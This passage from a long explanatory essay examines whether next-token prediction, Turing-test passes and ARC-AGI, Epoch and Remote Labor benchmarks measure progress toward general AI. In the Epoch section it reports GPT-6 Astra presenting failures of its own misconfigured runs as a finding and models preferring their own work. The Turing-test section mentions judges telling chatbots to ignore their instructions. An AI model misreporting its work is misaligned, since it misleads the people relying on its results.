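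Chomsky's later objection is harder to test. One of Aaronson's readers explained in 2023 that Chomsky accepts that language models are useful, and even uses one to transcribe speech, but thinks they will reveal little about how people produce language. No chatbot's success could settle that question, so anyone whose larger goal is a science of the human mind can consistently regard the development of language models as a detour.

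Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two language researchers, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only to predict strings can't learn what the strings mean. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the islanders' messages without seeing an island. It might pass for an islander in small talk, but if asked how to fight off a bear with sticks, it wouldn't know what a bear or a stick was. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question and some simple sums, and it failed at both.

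Later chatbots handle such requests easily, so the examples no longer support the argument. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, partly because the claim covers only models trained purely on prediction, whereas chatbots have had further training and many can process pictures. But in 2020 the bear example looked like a practical test of the claim, and chatbots now pass it.

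In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised a mathematical objection. He argued that if every token carries an independent risk *e* of taking an answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1 percent risk and 500 tokens, the probability is 0.7 percent, so long answers should almost always go wrong. But current models write working programs far longer than 500 tokens. The formula applies only if a model can't notice and correct its mistakes, and models trained to reason at length often do.

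In the autumn of 2024, doubts about scaling spread among people who had believed in it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines that scaling was dead, which followed reports that companies were gaining too little from ever larger training runs. The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which disappointed many people, seemed to confirm the doubts.

### Scaling laws

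The people who kept enlarging these models had a reason beyond optimism. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as builders increase the computing effort, the amount of text and the number of parameters together. A common form of the rule is

loss = E + A × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation. Researchers fit the constants a and b to the results of training runs. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because even a perfect reader can't be certain what a writer will put next. The rest of the loss is reducible.

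Suppose b is 0.05, close to the value that Kaplan and colleagues found. Ten times as much computation then multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. The results below assume that E is 1 and that the reducible part starts at 1.

| Computing effort | Reducible part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
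| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.63 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it and lowers the loss by slightly less. Halving the reducible part of the loss would take about a million times the original compute. A sceptic could fairly see this as a tree that gets harder to climb with every metre. The case for continuing was that the trend showed no sign of ending, and that small drops in loss had already brought large gains in ability.

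OpenAI used such a curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The team made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results, and the prediction was very accurate. Like the miniature wings in the Wrights' wind tunnel, the small models gave usable figures for the big one because the researchers measured something that changes predictably with size.

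However, an error in the original work shows the risk of extrapolating from small models. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla was a quarter the size of an earlier DeepMind model and was trained on over four times as much text with about the same computing power. It beat the earlier model on nearly every test. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had counted the parameters of very small models. Loss did keep falling as models grew, but the balance between model size and text that had looked best for small models used computing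 power inefficiently in large ones.

### Which skills appear

Researchers can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss what the model will be able to do. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10 percent of three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80 percent. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples.

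Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose the right answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with the same probability.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
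| 99% | 90% |

The skill in the left column improves steadily, but scores on a test that credits only perfect answers stay near zero and then jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly.

This explains many of the jumps well, but the word "mirage" overstates how much it explains. A ten-digit telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so the jump is real for anyone who needs the whole answer. Researchers also have to know which partial skill to measure before the jump occurs. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even when a smooth metric was used.

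Trends in particular skills can even reverse. The hindsight neglect test asks whether someone who won a bet was right to take it. For instance, the bet might have had a large chance of losing $900 and a small chance of winning $5. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse because they more often judged the decision by its outcome. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, though extending the trend would have predicted a very low score.

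Pachocki concedes in OpenAI's account that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. GPT-3.5, which had an average loss of about 0.99 on the company's code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had been testing their models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when they switched to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

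The unknown value of E makes these numbers hard to interpret. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would cut the reducible loss by about 16 percent if E were zero, but by nearly half if E were 0.6. Pachocki expects progress to look slower on the graph as models approach the floor, and each small gain to represent a larger jump in ability.

### The faster fall of 2026

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, and the graph has a sharp bend. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår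 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since put the multiple at between four and ten, depending on how one draws the lines.

People also disagree about the cause. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), finds this unsurprising in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and got two years of ordinary improvements at once. If so, a good deal of the recent progress is catching up, and the pace may not last.

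Some of the bend may come from how loss is measured. Loss is an average per token, and different models can split text into different tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 2 on a long word. The model that splits the word into four tokens has an average loss of 0.5, and the one that splits it into two has an average of 1, though both predicted the word equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how text was split after GPT-4, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the graph's shape was an artefact. thezvi doubts it, and a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could not by itself explain a bend in 2026.

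The flat stretch before the bend matters more for the stepping-stone question, because OpenAI's models improved greatly during it. In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several models' losses with their scores on an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
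| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 is far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is worse at solving problems, which helps explain why it disappointed people. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that prediction loss measures only the base model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve scientific problems or write code.

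Improvements in loss and ability have even sped up at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar combined measure, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. OpenAI's loss was barely changing then. Loss has fallen faster in 2026, but the index has so far not sped up to match. METR's tentative explanation, reported by Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when they write out their reasoning.

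Next-word prediction did not produce today's models alone, but it made the later stages of training possible. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, which is why the Atari agent made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An untrained network will almost never write a correct proof by accident, but a good base model sometimes will, and reinforcement learning can then reward it.

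The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the method, gives prediction less of the credit. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he argued that much of the recent progress in programming probably came from adding tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, not from larger models. He also complained that a well-known METR graph counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. He is right that models gain a lot from tools. But OpenAI's researchers had been giving its models mathematical problems for over a year before the breakthroughs, which came after a change of model. As thezvi says, this timing does not prove that the lower loss caused the breakthroughs, since much else was also improving.

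### The short chat again

Language models also did what the Loebner contestants never managed. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran two experiments for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), one with 126 students and one with 158 people they recruited online. A judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, could ask anything, and then had to pick the human. Over about a thousand games, judges chose the program this often:

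| Program | Share of games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score about 50 percent, because the judge would be guessing. Llama scored 56 percent, which was not statistically different from 50 percent. GPT-4.5 scored higher than a perfect imitation would, since judges picked it as the human nearly three times as often as they picked the real person. All four versions of Llama and GPT-4.5 beat the 30 percent that Turing had forecast for a five-minute conversation.

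The persona instructed the model to behave like a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the models were told only that they were in a Turing test and should try to seem human. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success, even though the model had the same knowledge in both conditions. This resembles PARRY's trick, because a shy young person has an excuse for short answers and gaps in knowledge. Unlike PARRY's trick, however, the persona did not help a program dodge questions it could not understand, so GPT-4.5 had to work out what the judge meant and how such a person would reply.

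Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges could recognise a simple program. They mostly could, though ELIZA still won almost a quarter of its games against real people. More surprisingly, GPT-4o without a persona did no better. It sounded like a chatbot, a style that judges in 2025 already knew. In an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, some judges had decided that ELIZA was too unhelpful to be a modern AI system and must be an uncooperative person.

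### What a pass means

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, accepts that machines now pass the Turing test and considers this an important event. He argues that Turing never meant to reward trickery. Turing had been content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence, but critics dismissed it as rule-bound and insisted on language. He chose conversation as a concession to them. Turing also wanted the machine to acquire its human failings by learning, without special coaching, and said in a 1951 broadcast that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result would be a gross form of cheating. Gonçalves therefore thinks a program built specifically to pass doesn't qualify. He blames the Loebner contests on Weizenbaum, who had described ELIZA as a form of Turing's test.

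This rule excludes Weintraub's program and Eugene Goostman, but it seems to allow GPT-4.5, which learned from text and whose builders had many other purposes. However, the page of instructions that gave GPT-4.5 its persona is a kind of coaching, and the model lost most of its games without it. One could reply that the instructions are minor compared with the training, and that human actors get instructions too. Turing's remarks don't clearly settle how much help is too much.

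Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks it would be better to ask whether a system consistently passes many Turing-type tests, with many judges, than whether it has passed "the" Turing test, since no single test has that status. He borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In friendly conversation, an ordinary person chats with the program and either notices nothing odd or doesn't care. In aggressive probing, an expert looks for weaknesses and implicitly compares the program with an ideally intelligent human, a comparison many people would fail.

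Jones and Bergen's judges could probe, but most made small talk or asked about feelings and daily life. Some had more success by writing something bizarre or telling their partner to ignore its instructions, tricks similar to those Weintraub had suggested for exposing his own program. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about five-minute friendly conversations with ordinary people, but much weaker evidence about a long interview with someone who knows where language models tend to fail.

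Rapaport does not think passing the Turing test would prove that a machine is intelligent. He reads Turing as replacing the question of whether a machine is intelligent with whether people take it to be. By that standard, he says, AI already passes in everyday use, since anyone who accepts an AI-written answer at the top of their search results has treated it as a knowledgeable person's reply. But this is a claim about people's habits, and ELIZA's admirers had the same habit. How the program produced its reply matters to whether the test is a stepping stone to general AI, and Rapaport sets that aside.

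Gonçalves connects the pass to method by crediting it with two discoveries: that models generalise better once they have enough data and computing effort, and that a program can master language from patterns of use without hand-written rules. Both findings are important, though the first is subject to the dispute about emergent abilities. But researchers made them by training and measuring models, and would have made them without a test in which a judge tries to pick the human.

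### What the chatbot contests contributed

The methods behind language models came from research on speech recognition and translation. Both fields kept next-word prediction in use after Shannon's early work, and translation research also produced the transformer. The open-ended prize that Shieber wanted could have rewarded such work if its committee had recognised its value.

In 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, by Daniel Adiwardana and colleagues at Google, compared Mitsuku, a five-time winner of the Loebner contest, with Meena, a model trained to predict the next token in social media conversations. Human raters marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second mark penalised all-purpose replies such as "I don't know". The average of the two marks was 86 percent for people, 79 for Meena and 56 for Mitsuku. Among versions of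 Meena, lower perplexity, which means better next-token prediction, correlated strongly with higher scores. Prediction accuracy therefore tracked the quality that the contests had tried to reward directly.

Loebner's prediction that a program able to pass the Turing test would also do well on other measures has held for language models. In a 2024 study by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 percent of one-to-one chats. GPT-4 had already answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly on a college-level biology exam, according to a passage by Bill Gates that Aaronson quoted. GPT-4.5 is ten points above GPT-4o on the capability index. But the same training produced both the conversation and the exam results, so passing the Turing test added little to what the exams had already shown. The short chat still ranks programs very poorly, since it puts ELIZA slightly ahead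 of GPT-4o.

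## ARC puzzles and games compared with real work

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, dismissed the Turing test and the Loebner Prize as a red herring. He thought Turing had meant his game as a device in a philosophical argument, and he objected that such contests rely on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence themselves. He was almost as critical of the tests that AI researchers preferred, such as chess and video games, even though their scores are objective.

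### What a high score can hide

We can safely assume that a person who plays chess very well is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with a general ability that would also have worked on other subjects. Chollet argues that we can't assume the same of a machine, because its builders can give it as much skill as they like. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or give it almost unlimited practice, as AlphaZero's did. In both cases, we can't tell from its score how well the program would learn anything else.

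Chollet concludes that no single skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine, except the skill of learning many new skills. He uses the same point to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a computer succeeds at something. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program belonged to the researchers who worked out how to write it.

He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A simplified version of his formula, for one task, is

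efficiency = (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The full version averages this over a wide range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test differs from the practice. It is zero if the simplest method that works during practice also works in the test, so a program gets no credit for repeating what it has practised. If two programs reach the same skill at the same new game, but one needed 10 units of knowledge and practice and the other needed 1,000, the first is 100 times as efficient.

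Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real person or program, because the formula defines them by the length of the shortest possible computer program for a job, and no general procedure can find that length. So Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that tries to keep the bottom of the fraction roughly equal for everyone. It uses only knowledge that nearly all people have from early childhood, such as what an object is, how to count and what "inside" means. The first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

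### A grid puzzle

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The following puzzle is a small imitation of one in the published collection. A dot is an empty cell, G is green and Y is yellow.

```
Example 1
input         output
. . . . .     . . . . .
. G G G .     . G G G .
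. G . G .     . G Y G .
. G G G .     . G G G .
. . . . .     . . . . .
```

Example 2
input               output
. G G G . . . .     . G G G . . . .
. G . G . . . .     . G . G . . . .
. G . G . . . .     . G . G . . . .
. . . . . . . .     . . . . . . . .
. . . . G G G G     . . . . G G G G
. . . . G . . G     . . . . G Y Y G
. . . . G G G G     . . . . G G G G

Test input
G G G G G . G G G .
G . . . G . G . . .
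G . . . G . G G G .
G G G G G . . . . .
```

In the first example, the cell could be yellow because it is in the middle of the grid, because it has green to its left and right, or because green surrounds it completely. The second example rules out the middle of the grid. It also rules out green to the left and right, because the cells inside the arch at the top have green on both sides but stay empty. This leaves the rule that yellow fills any space enclosed by green. In the test grid, the six cells inside the left-hand shape should turn yellow, and the right-hand shape should stay as it is because it has a gap on its right side. The answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

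Most people solve a puzzle like this in seconds. Memorising the answers to other puzzles doesn't help, but the rules draw on a limited stock of ideas, such as filling, mirroring and counting. A developer can generate any number of practice puzzles from them. Chollet's design therefore limits the advantage of factual knowledge but can't prevent practice from helping.

### A game without instructions

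The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, are small turn-based games on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the controls do or what counts as winning. After each action, a language model gets only a text description of the grid and the current level number.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played a game labelled s5i5. The report comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and that Chollet co-founded. In s5i5, the player clicks on parts of the screen, and the only way to begin is to click somewhere and compare the grid before and after. The player also has to guess which arrangement completes the level, and the only confirmation is that the next level begins. GPT-6 Astra found that clicking one position rotated something and clicking others made coloured parts longer or shorter. It recorded these effects in its own shorthand, so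 "rotate=(49,18)" gave the coordinates of the control for turning. It also kept a list of the current lengths and wrote out plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours.

Another game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra played it in a special setup that let it write and run code. It began with a small program to find a way through the maze, added the rules for combat when it met guards, and then added a model of how the patrols moved. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. Astra's approach is close to what an engineer would do, but the setup gave it more help than the human testers had, since they had no code or notepad.

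Players score higher when they need fewer actions, because each action gives them experience with the game. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. With the setup that OpenAI's models were designed for, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after the models could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this prediction was wrong for Astra.

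ARC Prize also states that people can solve every game, though this doesn't mean that an average person gets full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The next table gives the main results. In the standard setup, a model can keep only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning. The November 2026 figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's verified scores, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is from thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

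| Date | Test | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, preview version | 75.7% | Within a cost limit |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, preview version | 87.5% | 172 times as much computing |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3, released version | 3% | |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | $0.50 per puzzle |
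| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best models at launch | under 1% | Standard |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Adapted |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Standard |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Adapted |

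ARC-AGI-2 uses grid puzzles like those of the first version, but several rules often interact in one puzzle, or a rule changes with the context. o3's score fell to 3 percent, which suggests that it had learned something much narrower than the ability to work out new rules. A model with that ability should have lost only some ground on harder puzzles. Scores were near zero again when ARC-AGI-3 launched, whereas each new version should have lowered scores less than the one before if models were gradually running out of shortcuts.

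However, ARC Prize designs each new version to expose what current models can't do, so a low starting score partly reflects how it chooses the material. That choice less easily explains how quickly scores then rise. It took five years for any program to do well on ARC-AGI-1. A model passed 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2 after about twenty months, and on ARC-AGI-3 after six.

### What the adapted setup changed

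A language model playing a long game needs software to pass it the state of the game and keep a history. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8 percent on a set of puzzle games. This puzzled OpenAI's researchers, so they looked at how the official software handled the model's memory.

They found two problems. First, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh every turn. Second, the software deleted the oldest part of the history once the record passed 175,000 characters. In a long game, the model therefore lost its early experiments, which had often revealed the rules.

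OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises older history instead of deleting it. Neither setting contains information about the games. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September show how much the missing memory mattered. Users can set how much the model reasons.

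| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra did almost as well at the lowest effort setting as at the highest. In the standard setup, its score depended heavily on effort, and most of the extra reasoning probably went into making up for what the model had forgotten.

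The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and a test that wiped their memories after every move would not have measured how well they learn. ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it is the same for every company's models, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to win with nothing but its own notes. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately.

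Even the comparison between companies is open to dispute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, people disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features available for Claude. So Fable 5.2's lead of almost nine points over GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup may reflect the connection as well as the models.

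### General improvement, practice and setup

The effect of the setup is the easiest to isolate, because developers can change the setup without changing the model. Changing it moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points. Other developers report larger effects. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the team's own software raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. Engineers who write software for a particular kind of game can unintentionally build part of the solution into it, so a result like this is weaker evidence about the model than the results from OpenAI's two general-purpose settings.

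Setup can't be the whole explanation, though, because the newer models played the games much better. In the standard setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8, GPT-6 Astra 62.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3. With the memory settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3 percent on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100 percent on games that ARC Prize had not published.

It is harder to tell whether the models became better in general or had more practice at this kind of puzzle. Keeping the games unpublished prevents models from memorising solutions, but a company could still train a model on thousands of its own imitations. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public ARC training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published those puzzles for training, but part of the model's 2024 score therefore reflected skill gained from training on ARC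 puzzles.

The public contest on ARC-AGI-2 gives an idea of how much skill a model can gain from specialised practice. ARC Prize (2025) reports that 1,455 teams entered and that the best entry scored 24 percent at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. The winning team had trained a small model on a large supply of artificial puzzles. That model could do hardly anything except ARC puzzles, but it reached nearly two-thirds of the score of Claude Opus 4.5, the best standard commercial model at the time. The organisers also noticed that a Gemini 3 model used ARC's code for colours in its reasoning, although the question contained no mention of ARC or colours. Its training data had evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

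The same models also got better at games that nobody had designed as tests of AI, which is evidence of more general improvement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe trials of Slay the Spire, a long strategy card game. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is almost ten years old and the models had been trained on a lot of writing about it, so the researchers also tried the 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at its hardest level, compared with about 95 percent for top human players. Astra's superhuman result on ARC-AGI-3 compared it with ordinary members of the public playing short games for the first time, which is a much lower standard.

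My reading of the evidence would be hard to prove without the companies' training records, but both causes were probably at work.

### Epoch's work tasks

A test of general ability should help predict how well a model does on tasks outside it. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index discussed under language models, tried models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October, when six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, roughly the background a new employee would receive, and one attempt per task without help.

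The researchers graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The two top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

Puzzle scores would not reveal some of the errors. When Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's chart style but still produced a cluttered chart. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than at work that required judging what mattered.

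The second round followed in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In the hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

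A handful of tasks from one organisation is a small sample, and with one attempt at each, luck can move an average by several points. The standard is also high because Epoch hires specialists, and a draft that a specialist has to correct may still save hours. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. Removing tasks that models can do makes a result of zero on the rest less surprising.

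In both rounds, however, the Claude model did better against OpenAI's on the work than on the index. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index (169 to 166) but only level with it on the work. In November, their successors were level on the index, but Fable's was 17 points ahead on the work.

Users' reports suggest a reason. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Several people told him that it had finished mathematical projects that other models could not. At Every, a company of about 30 people that tries new models on its daily work, nobody who tested it switched to it, and the staff found that it stopped too soon on long coding jobs. A puzzle game has one correct outcome, so a player doesn't have to work out what a client wanted. The reports are impressions from people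 who chose to comment, but they fit the pattern in Epoch's grades.

### Why 82 percent can mean no finished tasks

Fable 5.2 met about four-fifths of the requirements but completed no task to standard. These results are compatible, and the arithmetic is the same as for the ten-digit sums in the dispute about emergent abilities. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others.

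| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent. A model that misunderstands a task will fail many of them together, so the true chance of a perfect result is higher than this. But as with the sums, once models start to finish some work, the amount they finish could increase quickly.

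The Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, may be at the start of such a rise. Human evaluators compare a model's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success only if a client would accept it as at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best program succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects when the index was new, and that Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8 percent. The newer models also had better software around them, so here too some of the gain came from the setup.

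### Do scores on different tests go together?

Psychologists found long ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many explain this by a general factor behind all the scores. Language models' scores on different tests are also correlated. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that a single number for each model accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in scores on a set of common benchmarks, including WinoGrande. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, fit the scores better than one.

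A strong overall correlation still allows large differences between two particular models. Suppose that scores on a benchmark index and scores on real work have a correlation of 0.9 across many models, and that the work scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 20 points. Among models with the same index score, the work scores would then have a standard deviation of

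20 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 8.7 points

The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 12 points (8.7 times the square root of two), so about one pair in six would differ by 17 points or more. Epoch's result is therefore quite compatible with a strong general factor. It mainly shows that the factor is of little use in choosing between two leading models, because their index scores are nearly the same.

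Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, are more sceptical about ARC in particular. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models with higher ARC scores often did not have higher ratings. The models' ARC results also did not match their results on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting information from text. This is fair evidence that ARC was a poor guide to choosing a model in 2025. It is weaker evidence about today's models, because o3 and most others then scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2, and a test that nearly every model fails can't rank them. LMArena voters also reward a pleasant style, not just useful answers.

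They propose to stop looking for an underlying trait and define generality as average performance over a broad range of tasks. They add that the average alone is not enough. Two models can have the same average when one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails occasionally on easy ones, and an employer would much rather have the first. Epoch's index can't show this difference because it gives each model one number.

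For a larger review, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Many claimed to measure abilities such as reasoning without a definition that others would accept, and only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. The review recommends that designers define the ability, keep other abilities from affecting the score and choose tasks that represent the whole range they care about. ARC does well on the first recommendation because Chollet began with a definition. The standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 did badly on the second because the score depended on how well a model coped with losing its memory. On the third, ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and leave out the open-endedness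 of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

### Tracking progress and overstating it

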